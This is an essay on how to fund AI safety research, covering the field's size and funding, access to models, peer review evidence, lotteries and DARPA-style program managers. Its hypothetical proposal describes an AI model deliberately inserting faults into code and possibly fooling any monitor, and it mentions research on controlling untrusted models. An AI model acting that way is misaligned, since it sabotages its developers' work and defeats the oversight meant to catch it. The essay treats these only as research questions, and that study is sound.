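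Two of these problems are worse in AI safety. Some of the long-term benefit is harm that never happens, which is hard to credit to any grant. And only the company that builds a model can put a new safety method into it, so a manager who finds something that works may still have to persuade a firm that gains nothing by adopting it.

### Computing in 1962 and AI safety in 2026

| | Computing in the early 1960s | AI safety research in 2026 |
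|---|---|---|
| People | A few groups; ARPA funded nine organizations in 1963 | Roughly 600 technical researchers in 2025, possibly twice that |
| Money | About $15 million a year from IPTO for university research | Perhaps $1.8 billion this year from outside funders, for all kinds of safety work |
| Equipment | Laboratories ran their own computers, often with government money | AI companies own the strongest models |
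| Users | The researchers themselves, then the military | AI companies, then governments and the public |
| Sign of success | The system ran and people used it | No agreed measure |

Estimates of how many people work in AI safety are rough. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 67 active organizations with the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical researchers, up from about 300 in its author's 2022 estimate. Another 500 people do policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The author checked each organization's staff page, LinkedIn and publications, then made what they call an intuitive guess. Readers objected that the numbers for Google DeepMind and Anthropic looked low. One noticed that the author keeps revising past years upward and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. The author attributed part of the revision to a simpler method of estimating earlier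 years, but accepted that the company figures might be too low.

In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist asked the London firm Glass.ai to search public profiles and websites for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (the article also appeared in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*). Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety, including 119 at Anthropic. That is about 3% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employ. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but declined to give their own.

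Glass.ai's count of 373 people at four companies and the count of 600 for the whole field show that a large part of the field, quite possibly half, is on company payrolls. They don't show that most of it works for the four companies, because Glass.ai included people who protect chatbot users' mental health and outsiders who report security flaws for a reward, while the count of 600 was meant to cover full-time safety research. ARPA's researchers in the 1960s were mostly at universities and nonprofit institutes, where its money could change what they did. A foundation cannot easily redirect someone whom Anthropic or Google already pays.

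Funding from outside the AI companies is growing much faster than the number of technical researchers. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 list of foundations and other donors, add up to about $550 million given in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026, most of it from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. These totals are best guesses. The list counts some money twice, includes policy and training as well as technical research, and estimates one funder's full-year total by doubling its figure for the first half. Even so, the technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year, so funders would need to find many new researchers or give existing groups far more money.

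The bulletin omits governments. *A genealogy of AI safety* claims that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its examples include $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British agency inspired by ARPA. But the database behind it records only about $335 million in itemized grants from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, and the bulletin estimates that Coefficient Giving alone gave more than that in 2025. Governments now fund a substantial part of the field, but the claim that they fund most of it is probably a result of grants missing from the database.

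IPTO's $15 million a year for universities would be roughly $150 million in today's prices, so AI safety already has several times as much outside money. But that money has less influence in its field than IPTO's did, because today's AI companies have enormous private capital.

Trusted computing researchers in the 1960s could also find out quickly when their work failed, while trusted AI safety researchers today may not. People at MIT used time-sharing every day and could tell when it broke, and it was clear whether the ARPANET had carried a message. A safety method may seem to work for years until a rare failure shows that it doesn't, which is why DARPA asks for ways to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes instead of average performance.

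DARPA has closer ties to users than the foundations do. The January 2026 workshop that shaped AI Forge included officials from over fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, which need reliable systems for their own work. Azoulay and colleagues consider such a customer less important than a clear mission, because the military now buys only a small share of the world's computers and chips. The customer may matter more for AI safety than they suggest, since an agency that buys AI systems can require safety features that a foundation can only recommend.

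### Access to models and computing power

The work outside researchers can do depends on the access companies give them. Anyone who can send questions to a model can study its behavior. To find out why it behaves that way, a researcher usually needs its weights, the numbers it learned in training. To test whether a different kind of training would make the model safer, a researcher needs the weights and enough computing power to at least partly retrain it. Companies usually keep the weights of their strongest models secret, for commercial reasons and because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards.

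Some developers publish their weights, and Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without the largest models, so interpretability is a good subject for universities. But a university group that has studied only small models can't be sure its findings hold in stronger systems, because fixes carry over poorly between models. According to Schmidt Sciences, leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models.

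A large grant only partly solves an outside laboratory's lack of access to leading models. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, one of the better-funded outside laboratories, received commitments for that amount from several donors in 2025. It could rent a lot of computing power with that money. But Delaney and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a single leading model already cost tens of millions of dollars, and no grant obliges a company to share its models' weights.

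ARPA's money gave researchers more independence because it paid for the machines they needed. It also let Roberts refuse them new computers, and AI companies now hold that power over equipment. A company can end a researcher's access or make it conditional on seeing results before publication, and a group that depends on the company may avoid questions that could put its access at risk, even if no one asks it to.

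DARPA has tried to deal with this by involving the companies. AI Forge promises university teams access to advanced models and large amounts of computing power, and eight leading AI companies joined the workshop where participants agreed on the research challenges. Universities could not buy this access with a foundation grant. In return, companies whose products the researchers will study had a say in the questions. One of the challenges is to find ways to trace a failure without seeing inside the model, which would leave researchers less dependent on company permission.

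Working inside a company does not guarantee access either. In 2023, OpenAI announced a safety team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Within a year, according to Mint, OpenAI had dissolved the team and both its leaders had left. A funder who trusts an outside group therefore needs to ask which models the group can use, who can revoke that access, and whether the research could continue without it.

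### A five-year award in a field that changes every few months

IPTO committed money up to three years ahead, and renewal was normal. The systems that AI safety researchers study change much faster than that. DARPA plans to revise its list of AI Forge challenges every six months. If a manager took 18 months to design a program, as some do at ARPA-E, DARPA would have revised the list three times before the program funded any researchers.

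Research topics in AI safety also grow quickly. Delaney and colleagues found no papers by companies through July 2024 on controlling untrusted AI, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is inclined to act against its developer's wishes. In 2026 AI control is one of AI Forge's three research areas, although DARPA uses the term more broadly. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 34 papers on the internal mechanisms of models in 2020 and 657 in 2025. Someone writing a five-year plan in 2020 would have missed much of this growth.

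These examples are evidence against long plans more than against long awards. IPTO's centers of excellence had no detailed five-year plan, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute lets the scientists it funds change direction when they see something better. This freedom matters more in a fast-moving field. A contract that fixes the model, the method and the test in advance would tie a group to an obsolete system or force it to renegotiate every few months.

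Some questions also outlast the models being studied. Researchers have worked for years on how people can supervise a system whose answers they cannot check themselves, and the question becomes more pressing with each stronger model. Schmidt Sciences asks for approaches that will resist becoming obsolete. Long awards make sense for such problems if the group can keep switching to current models. A year may be too long for work on one product's current weaknesses, so award length should depend on the type of question.

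### Labor or judgment

AI agents may change what a safety grant needs to fund. AI Forge's guide treats them as participants in building AI, since they already write code, create synthetic data and adjust other models. If agents can also run experiments, a small group could do the work of a larger one, and the number of full-time researchers would become a less reliable measure of how much research the field can do.

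It is less clear whether agents can judge the results. One open problem on DARPA's list is how to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, including research on AI itself. Code and proofs are fairly easy to check, but hypotheses and explanations are harder, especially once the system knows more than the people reading its work. DARPA also warns that automated explanations can be fluent but false. It wants automated judges and ways to find out whether those judges are reliable.

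Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, has an extra problem because the agents doing the research may have the faults that researchers are trying to find. Delaney and colleagues describe early experiments in which a weaker model supervised a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems beyond their ability. In another approach, two models argue in front of a human judge. Both methods are meant to extend limited human judgment, but a person still has to decide whether they worked.

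If AI agents take over much of the routine work, the scarce people will be those who can choose a worthwhile question and recognize a wrong answer. Training programs already produce many beginners, while experienced researchers who can supervise them are hard to hire. That favors giving a few experienced researchers large budgets, much as Licklider did, with a good part of the money going to computing power instead of staff. It also makes choosing the wrong person more harmful, because a group with thousands of agents could produce many plausible results before anyone noticed that its basic assumption was wrong.

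## Deciding who judges proposals when experts disagree

At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose grants researchers have studied more than any others, an application goes first to a committee of outside scientists in its field. Two or more members write detailed reviews before the meeting, and the committee then gives the application a numerical rating. For most of the period studied, NIH converted the rating into a percentile ranking the application against others from the same committee, and generally funded applications in that order until the money ran out.

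The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American research outside medicine, gives its staff more discretion. According to the National Research Council's *Managing the Space Sciences* (1995), NSF program officers collected an average of 5.5 reviews per proposal and then made an independent recommendation, though they departed from the reviews mostly for proposals in the middle of the ranking. Even so, *Choose Your Moments*, a working paper on peer review and risk, notes that agencies typically decide by a simple average of the scores.

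Suppose five reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 10. Proposal A gets a 7 from every reviewer, and Proposal B gets 10, 10, 6, 4 and 3. A's mean is 7.0 and B's is 6.6, so a funder that averages scores and can afford only one proposal picks A, even though no reviewer thought it was outstanding.

Averaging reviewers' scores works well if a proposal's value is usually close to its score. It works less well for a funder who wants a few very large successes and can tolerate many failures. Suppose each proposal like A produces 7 units of value, while one in five proposals like B produces 50 units and the rest produce nothing. Ten awards to proposals like A are worth 70 units, and ten to proposals like B are worth 100 on average. But if only one in ten proposals like B succeeds, ten awards are worth 50 on average, and the panel was right to prefer A. A funder therefore needs to know whether a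 split panel indicates unusual promise or only that reviewers see things differently.

B's chances also depend on who happens to read it. The funder could have chosen a panel of three from the same five reviewers in ten ways. B would have beaten A on three of those panels and lost on the other seven, and its average score would have ranged from 4.3 to 8.7.

### How well scores predict results

Reviewers' scores do help predict a grant's results. Two economists followed 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 and counted the papers, citations and patents that came from each. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, produced 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. The economists controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, field and university, so the reviewers were finding something in the proposals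 that a résumé would not show.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) then reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. Among the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, they found that scores were a poor guide to which grants would be more productive. NIH funded 14% of applications in 2013, so many of its hardest choices fell within that range. The two findings are compatible because scores help to separate strong applications from weak ones but are much less useful for ranking the strongest.

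Reviewers also agree more about bad proposals than good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* set a hypothetical funding cutoff and checked whether pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of it. The pairs agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of the difference comes from where the cutoff lay, since a small difference in scores can move a strong application across it.

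Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, directly tested the idea behind proposal B. They studied 227 applications in medicine and biology that had won funding through the American Institute of Biological Sciences, out of 2,063 submitted. Most had about ten reviewers. Applications with better average scores earned more citations, and the best-scoring ones earned about twice the average for their field. Disagreement among the reviewers predicted neither more citations nor a wider spread in citations. A funder would expect a wider spread if reviewers tended to disagree about risky projects that either fail or succeed greatly.

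This is the best evidence here against favoring B, but it leaves out most proposals like B. Proposals with one enthusiast and several doubters had average scores too low to win funding, so they never entered the sample. The disagreements Barnett and colleagues could study came mostly from one critic giving a low score to a proposal everyone else liked, so their result is weak evidence about proposals that only one or two reviewers loved.

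All these studies also use citations as a main measure of success, which is questionable for AI safety. Work on a danger that no company has yet encountered could be more valuable than another paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback and still attract far fewer citations.

### How much reviewers agree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers rate 25 applications in a close copy of NIH's process. They found no agreement among the reviewers about the applications' quality, in either the scores or the written comments. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

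Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer together, but different panels settled on different opinions. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and 0.8 counts as reliable. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but -0.05 between panels.

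However, these reviewers had an unusually hard task. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, NIH had already funded every proposal, some immediately and others after revision. The set contained no bad proposals, so the reviewers had no chance to show that they could recognize one.

A large European study looks much better for peer review. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) examined 24,897 proposals to a European Union program. Three reviewers scored each proposal separately, then met to agree on a result. The typical score differed from the average for its proposal by 5.4 points out of 100, and at least one of the three reviewers clearly disagreed in only about 14% of cases. The meeting seldom changed the result much.

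Reviewers can give similar scores and still be unreliable at ranking proposals. For *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Of the four, the Foundation Dam had the closest scores between reviewers but the least reliable single reviews. Most applications there received similar scores, so even small differences between reviewers could change the ranking. Pina and his coauthors' figure could have the same weakness if most of the European proposals scored within a narrow range.

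Hesselberg and colleagues define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, as opposed to differences between reviewers or chance. For a single review it was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging more reviews raises it according to a standard formula:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At the Research Council of Norway, the reliability of one review was 0.23. Four reviewers would give a reliability of 0.54, and it would take eleven to pass 0.75, the usual threshold for "good." The other three funders would have needed between eight and fourteen.

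AI safety could not easily supply that many reviewers. If a funder received 200 proposals and wanted eleven reviews of each, it would need 2,200 reviews. The field has roughly 600 full-time technical researchers, so each would have to write nearly four, and more if applicants and their close colleagues were excluded.

Finding better or more consistent reviewers would not help much either. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), Pier's team found that individual reviewers were consistent, but reviewers who found the same number of weaknesses gave different scores. Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers reduced disagreement by only about 1.5% in the Norwegian data. Reviews by hand-picked specialists showed 15% more disagreement than the panels' reviews, although the specialists may have received the most complicated applications.

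Changing the review method can matter as much as changing the reviewers. *Applicants as reviewers*, published in September 2026, compared an ordinary panel with a system in which applicants judged one another's proposals. From the same set, the applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven, but only three were on both lists. The panel had shortlisted nine of the applicants' ten, so the two methods agreed much more on which proposals deserved serious attention than on which should win.

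### Whether panels penalize new ideas

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real grant competition on diseases of the hormone system at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers from the school, only some of whom worked on these diseases. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

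Boudreau and colleagues compared the subject keywords of each proposal with those of each reviewer's own papers. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point out of ten between the closest and most distant reviewers. Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so expertise itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws, and they found no sign that reviewers were marking down rivals.

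The researchers measured novelty by how many pairs of keywords in a proposal had never appeared together in a published paper. Scores rose with a little novelty but fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. The evidence for this is weaker than for the result on expertise, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. The researchers controlled for factors such as the applicant's record and the proposal's length and subject, but could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

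Other scientists may also be slow to accept novel work after it appears. In 2017 the economists Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied papers that drew on earlier sources nobody had combined before. These papers took longer than others to attract citations, and their citation counts varied more, but in the long run they were more likely to be among the most cited. A funder who judged such work after three years could easily mistake it for a failure.

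In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined more than 100,000 NIH grants between 1980 and 2015 to see which were renewed, meaning that the scientist received more money to continue the project. They measured risk in four ways: extreme results, work that disrupted earlier research, a change from the scientist's previous direction, and a subject unlike those of others in the field. On all four measures, riskier grants were renewed at markedly lower rates, and the penalty was larger for new investigators.

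The study covers only renewals. Azoulay (2023) proposes that NIH use its records of rejected applications to check whether the same penalty applies to first awards, and that it test reforms with randomized trials. If the penalty applies only to renewals, a funder could reduce it by making longer awards, without changing how it first chooses people.

Reviewers' attitude to risk may explain some of the caution and the disagreement. In an experiment presented at the Peer Review Congress, perceived risk dominated reviewers' scores and was an important source of disagreement between them. The reviewers judged invented scenarios, so they might behave differently when real money is involved.

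### Experts without shared standards

Reviewers in an established field usually share what historians of science call a paradigm. Boudreau and colleagues describe it as agreement about what to observe, which questions are worth asking, which methods are likely to work and what a legitimate answer might look like. Two reviewers who share a paradigm may disagree about whether a drug trial is large enough, but both understand why its size matters.

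AI safety has no single paradigm of this kind. Suppose proposal B would test whether a monitoring program can catch an AI model that deliberately puts faults in the code it writes. The first reviewer expects companies to rely on models they can't fully trust, and gives the proposal a 10 because it could prevent a disaster soon. The second gives it a 10 for similar reasons. The third likes the experiment but doubts a company would adopt the result, and gives it a 6. The fourth wants to change what models aim for, believes a sufficiently capable model will fool any monitor, and gives it a 4. The fifth thinks safety money should go to harms that AI systems already cause, and gives it a 3.

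All five reviewers could agree that the experiment is well designed. Their scores differ because they expect different dangers, and the funder can learn almost nothing about this disagreement from their average score of 6.6. Discussing the method further or adding a sixth reviewer wouldn't help unless the funder knows which view of the danger it wants to support.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as progress. In interpretability, one reviewer may want a complete explanation of a small model, while another only values a rough tool that works on the strongest ones. A proof about an idealized agent may look like a foundation to one person and irrelevant to someone working on current systems. Better tests would settle some of these arguments, but the field doesn't have them yet.

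Barnett and colleagues suggest distinguishing disagreements about a proposal's methods from disagreements about its goals. When reviewers disagree about methods, one of them may have found a fault that will make the project fail. Judgments about goals are more subjective, and a lone enthusiast may turn out to be right. A funder of AI safety research could ask reviewers to score separately whether a project will work and whether it matters. It could then reject proposals with serious faults in their methods, and decide for itself when reviewers are split over a proposal's importance.

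A lack of shared standards may affect scores less than this example implies. In the Norwegian data, disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences, but the gap was only about 13% of the average disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues also note that an Austrian study, using a different measure, found reviews more reliable in the humanities than in the biosciences. Reviewers in well-established fields also disagree a lot. The source of the disagreement may be a more distinctive problem for AI safety than its size, because adding reviewers or clarifying instructions cannot settle which danger matters most.

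### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the others would reject. Either of the reviewers who gave B a 10 could use a ticket to fund it despite the three lower scores. Each reviewer gets very few tickets, often only one, so using one shows that the reviewer believes strongly in the proposal.

In *Science*, a report he wrote for President Trump as White House science adviser, Kratsios (2026) recommends wider use of tickets. He thinks the power to make a bold choice attracts better reviewers, and he cites a private Danish foundation that combines tickets with anonymous proposals so that reviewers can't simply back famous names. The NSF has begun a pilot. But Kratsios gives no figures comparing the results of projects chosen by ticket with those of other projects. His case rests mainly on the faults of averaging, and he suggests that NIH randomly assign tickets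 to some of its committees to find out whether they work.

Barnett's finding that disagreement among reviewers doesn't predict citations is sometimes a reason to doubt tickets, but his sample mostly lacked the proposals that a ticket would rescue. Boudreau's results give tickets some indirect support, since the most novel proposals scored worse and a ticket would let one reviewer overrule those scores. But specialists were also harsher than outsiders, so the reviewer most willing to use a ticket might be the one who understands the proposal least. A funder could reduce this risk by giving tickets only to reviewers who know the subject and requiring them to answer the critics in writing.

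Proposals would be harder to anonymize in AI safety than in a large medical field, because a reviewer can often guess which of a few dozen groups proposed an experiment, and may have worked there. Tickets therefore need the same conflict-of-interest rules as any other award.

Some people oppose any weakening of peer review. Neal Lane, who ran the NSF from 1993 to 1998, says in Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's 'golden age of science' report* that expert review has been the gold standard for decades. His objection applies more strongly to replacing panels than to tickets, which leave the panel in place and change only a few of its decisions.

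### Lotteries among good proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Pier's team suggested a modified lottery of this kind after finding so little agreement among reviewers. Their evidence supports a partial lottery more than it supports a general attack on peer review, because the reviewers were choosing among applications that NIH had already judged good enough to fund. Fang's result supports the same conclusion.

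A lottery's entry rules determine whether it helps unusual ideas. If every proposal with an average of at least 6.5 enters, A and B have equal chances. If the minimum is 7, B never enters, and the lottery only chooses among proposals the panel already liked. Barnett and colleagues describe another version, in which the funder first funds the proposals that reviewers agree are excellent, then draws from those that split the panel but won some high scores. B would enter this draw, while A, which nobody rated highly, might not.

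A lottery over too wide a range of proposals would waste what reviewers know, because the economists' study of NIH grants shows that scores predict output across the whole range of funded grants, though poorly near the top. A sensible lottery would therefore include only the proposals that reviewers can't reliably tell apart. The Norwegian figures suggest that this group could be fairly large when each proposal has only three or four reviews.

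Results from lotteries would be stronger evidence than these indirect arguments. According to Kratsios, Britain's Metascience Unit, a government office that studies how to fund research, reported on partly random awards in its first year, but he does not describe what it found. Lotteries make such results easier to get. When chance decides which of several equally good applicants are funded, a funder can compare the two groups years later and be somewhat confident that the money caused any difference.

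Lotteries suit small awards better than the large ones that ARPA made. If a funder awards 100 grants of $200,000 by lottery, a few poor picks hardly matter. If it picks five laboratories that way and gives each $4 million, all five could be working on the same problem, with none on the others. A funder might do better to use a lottery for first awards to unknown researchers, then choose the recipients of larger awards after seeing their work.

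### Scores that reward disagreement

A funder can also change the arithmetic. Instead of ranking proposals by their average, it could add a small bonus for the spread of the scores:

adjusted score = average + (0.15 × standard deviation)

A has a standard deviation of zero, so its adjusted score remains 7.0. B's standard deviation is 2.94, which adds 0.44 to its average of 6.6 and puts it ahead at 7.04. The bonus needs to be small because if the funder added the whole standard deviation, B would score 9.54, and its harshest reviewer could raise that to 9.60 by lowering their rating from 3 to 2.

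Many scientists seem to want something other than a simple average of reviewers' scores. *Choose Your Moments* describes an experiment in which a large sample of active biomedical researchers chose between proposals, and their choices differed systematically from funding agencies' usual practice. But this is evidence about scientists' preferences, and they could prefer risky proposals without being good at recognizing which will succeed.

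A bonus for disagreement also rewards proposals whose critics are right. Suppose B's two lowest scores came from reviewers who noticed that the monitoring experiment had no proper comparison group. The formula would count that serious fault in B's favor. A golden ticket is safer because a person has to read the objections and decide that they are wrong. Given Barnett's result, a funder has little reason to use the formula for its whole budget.

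### Whether one manager's judgment solves the problem

A program manager who likes proposal B can overrule the doubters and fund it, as Roberts did with the ARPANET. This is quick, but it doesn't address the reviewers' reasons for disagreeing. The decision then depends on the manager's judgment alone, and the Norwegian data suggest that another person reading the same proposal would often reach a different conclusion.

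A manager has advantages over a proposal reviewer, including more time to get to know a subject and its researchers. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviews requiring more time and responsibility showed only about 6% less disagreement, and that specialist knowledge alone did not reduce disagreement. The most important advantage is that a manager can choose projects as a set. A panel that scores each proposal separately may fund five versions of the most popular idea. A manager who knows that researchers disagree about whether to monitor models or change what they aim for can fund a strong group on each side and see which makes progress.

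That advantage disappears if the manager belongs to one side without noticing or caring. A manager who thinks monitoring is pointless could leave it out of the program for years, and no record would show that half the field disagreed. Panels also hide dissent, because they report one agreed score instead of the individual ones. Kratsios adds that panels let officials attribute a decision to "the scientific community," so nobody has to answer for it.

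For AI safety, it is safer for a manager to collect written reviews from people who hold different views, before the reviewers meet or learn what the manager thinks. The reviewers would look mainly for faults, because they are better at finding faults than at predicting successes. The manager would then decide which problems matter and write down why they overruled any serious objection. This takes some time, but three or four reviews are enough because the funder would use them to find arguments, not to calculate a reliable average.

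Giving officials the power to fund projects without outside review doesn't guarantee that they will use it. In the early 1990s the NSF let its program officers spend up to 5% of their budgets this way on small, risky projects, partly to answer complaints that its usual process was too conservative. According to the National Research Council, they spent between 1% and 3% on average.

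## Choosing program managers and setting their authority

The NSF's program officers had permission to fund risky projects on their own judgment, but most barely used it. A funder that wants discretion to affect what gets funded has to design the job around it and hire people who want to use it. The DARPA program manager role is the best-documented example of such a job.

### What a DARPA manager does

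Fuchs studied how managers in DARPA's microelectronics office supported four chip technologies between 1992 and 2008. The managers began by looking for promising directions, asking the military what it needed and researchers what was becoming possible. They rarely supplied the original ideas. While discussing carbon nanotubes with Paul Robinson of Sandia National Laboratories, one manager decided to call Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, who arrived within two days. Charles Lieber came from Harvard. Robinson, Smalley and Lieber had never published together.

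Managers also looked for separate groups working on a common theme. Jason Woo of UCLA showed one manager a chart with two data points, suggesting that adding germanium to silicon changed its electrical properties in a predictable way. The manager told him that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third, which Woo faxed the next day. The manager sent Woo a small sum, then called Bernard Meyerson at IBM, who was already looking at the same effect, and gave him about $2 million. At other times managers paid rivals to try different solutions to one problem.

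DARPA required the groups it funded to present their results to each other at workshops. Fuchs thinks this mattered because leading scientists tend to keep early findings within their own institutions. Program managers also lent new ideas credibility. One recalled going back to Intel three or four times to insist that a project was important, until the company's board heard about it and Intel set up a division to do the work. A professor told Fuchs that the NSF was more willing to fund an idea once DARPA had. Managers did not plan to support a technology forever, so they needed companies or other agencies to take over.

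A manager of AI safety research would need to win over AI companies in the same way. In *ARPA*, a later set of slides, Fuchs quotes a comparison of a program manager to an orchestra conductor, who plays no instrument but has to understand them all.

Fuchs's interviews are better evidence of what managers did than of how much difference they made. She found many of her interviewees through other interviewees, and all four technologies had won DARPA's support, so she could not compare them with similar technologies that lacked it. IBM was already working on silicon-germanium before the manager called. One professor complained to her that the companies at a DARPA workshop were "all doing the same thing." That may help chipmakers, who need their parts to work together. In AI safety, a manager who steered everyone toward one approach could leave some dangers unstudied.

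### Meetings, visits and too many programs

Joshua Elliott, a physicist by training who managed DARPA programs from 2017 to 2023, described the daily work in the Statecraft interview *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. One of his programs aimed to build AI that could understand and coach a small human team. Elliott divided it into AI agents, psychology and testing, and looked for a single group to build a virtual game and use it to test everyone else's work.

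Once a program started, its lead researchers, sometimes as many as 200, met every six months. Working groups held calls five times a week. Elliott also traveled the country and spent whole days examining each group's work. He briefed his own superiors only about once a year, so he had far more freedom than the researchers he funded. Licklider also visited his groups but supervised them much less closely.

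Elliott told Statecraft that he took too long to learn how much of the job was managing people. He also ran too many programs at once. Even with good support staff, he said, things slip when a manager has eight programs and is trying to hand fourteen technologies to users. The limited term encourages managers to take on too much, because an ambitious manager who has won approval for one program is already thinking about the next.

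### Whether managers choose well

ARPA-E provides the best evidence on program managers' choices because its records show when managers overruled the outside reviewers. Reviewers score each proposal from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, qualifications and management plan, and applicants can reply to the reviewers' comments. The manager then recommends projects to the agency's director, who nearly always agrees.

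Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 ARPA-E proposals from 2009 to 2015, averaging three reviews each. Both took part in Azoulay and colleagues' review of the ARPA model, so their paper adds detail about ARPA-E's choices but doesn't independently confirm that review. To see which projects a ranking by review score would have rejected, they set a cutoff for each program based on how many proposals it funded. In a battery program that funded 9 of 74 proposals, for example, the cutoff was the ninth-highest score. They counted any project a manager chose from below the cutoff as "promoted."

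Of 165 finished projects, 55% had average scores below the funding cutoff. If managers had ignored the scores, the share would have been closer to 69%. Each extra point in a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, but the average score and the program together explained only about 13% of the variation in managers' choices.

The managers were more likely to select a proposal if one reviewer scored it highly, and a low score from another reviewer did not noticeably hurt its chances. An ARPA-E manager would therefore probably have taken proposal B, which two of its five reviewers loved, more seriously than its average score of 6.6 alone would warrant. Managers also preferred proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score, though only about 2% of reviews used the word.

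Reviewers' scores for applicants' qualifications had little or no relation to managers' choices. The managers may have relied on their own knowledge of the applicants. Still, this evidence is more about choosing ideas than about choosing people to trust, as Licklider did.

The promoted projects did about as well as the others in the short run. Across all 165 projects, 45% produced a publication, 42% a patent application, and 32% some sign of commercial progress, such as private investment. But the sample is small, so the true gap in patent applications between promoted projects and the rest could plausibly be 20 percentage points in either direction. Projects with an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, but one or two such results could easily turn up by chance among the 15 comparisons Goldstein and Kearney made.

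The study's main weakness is that Goldstein and Kearney could compare funded projects only with other funded projects. Suppose 45% of promoted projects publish something, and so do 45% of the funded projects with high scores. The managers chose badly if 60% of the high-scoring proposals they rejected would also have led to publications, but well if only 30% would have. Nobody followed the rejected proposals, so the study cannot distinguish between these cases. Managers also supervised the projects they had picked, which could have improved the results. The study is a working paper that was not peer reviewed, and Kearney is an investor with a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

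The NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research, awarded without outside review, gave officers even more freedom over small sums. Officers made 4,972 of these awards between 1990 and 2006, averaging a little over $50,000. Researchers usually talked to an officer before sending a proposal of a few pages. In 2005 the NSF approved 76% of these proposals, more than three times its rate for reviewed ones, because officers and researchers had already worked out which ideas were suitable.

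*Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) assessed the grants for the NSF using citations, patents, interviews and a survey. It linked more than 10% of the projects to transformative results, meaning results that go beyond a field's accepted theories or methods, and called this a success beyond expectations. Wagner and Alexander had expected significant outcomes from about 10% of projects and spectacular ones from about 1%, so the result is much more surprising if they counted only spectacular outcomes as transformative than if they also counted significant ones.

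Wagner and Alexander had no comparison group, and much of their evidence came from officers and researchers who had reason to think well of the grants. An equal number of ordinary NSF grants might have done as well. The Federation of American Scientists calls the program "wildly effective," which goes well beyond what Wagner and Alexander could show. They thought that so many successes meant officers were still choosing safe projects. A 2001 review found that the grants took up about 0.6% of the agency's budget, far below the 5% limit, and Wagner and Alexander suspect that the NSF did not reward risk. The Good Science Project has proposed managers whose only job would be to make small, fast grants, so that the grants would no longer be a sideline.

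DARPA's record against the NSF's is also mixed once award size is taken into account. *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding* (Piore, Colatat and Reynolds, 2015) found that 12.9% of DARPA's awards at MIT from 1997 to 2008 led to a patent, against 3.0% of the NSF's. But the average DARPA award was about $2.1 million and the average NSF award about $560,000. DARPA spent $7.1 million per patent and the NSF $6.5 million. DARPA did better on start-ups, spending $54.5 million for each one against the NSF's $83.6 million. The agencies also fund different kinds of research. DARPA declined to give Piore and colleagues its own data, arguing that the only measure of its success was its contribution to the military's mission.

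Together, these studies suggest that managers can overrule reviewers without obvious short-term damage, but none shows that managers choose better than a panel would have.

### An expert with a stake or an outsider

DARPA's program managers usually arrive with a technology they want to develop, and Piore and colleagues thought their commitment sounded almost like an obsession. Elliott said the biggest part of the job interview was a practice pitch for a program. DARPA looked for ambitious ideas, drive and the ability to communicate, and gave little thought to management experience. Elliott estimated that nine out of ten managers end up running a modified version of their original program or something else entirely.

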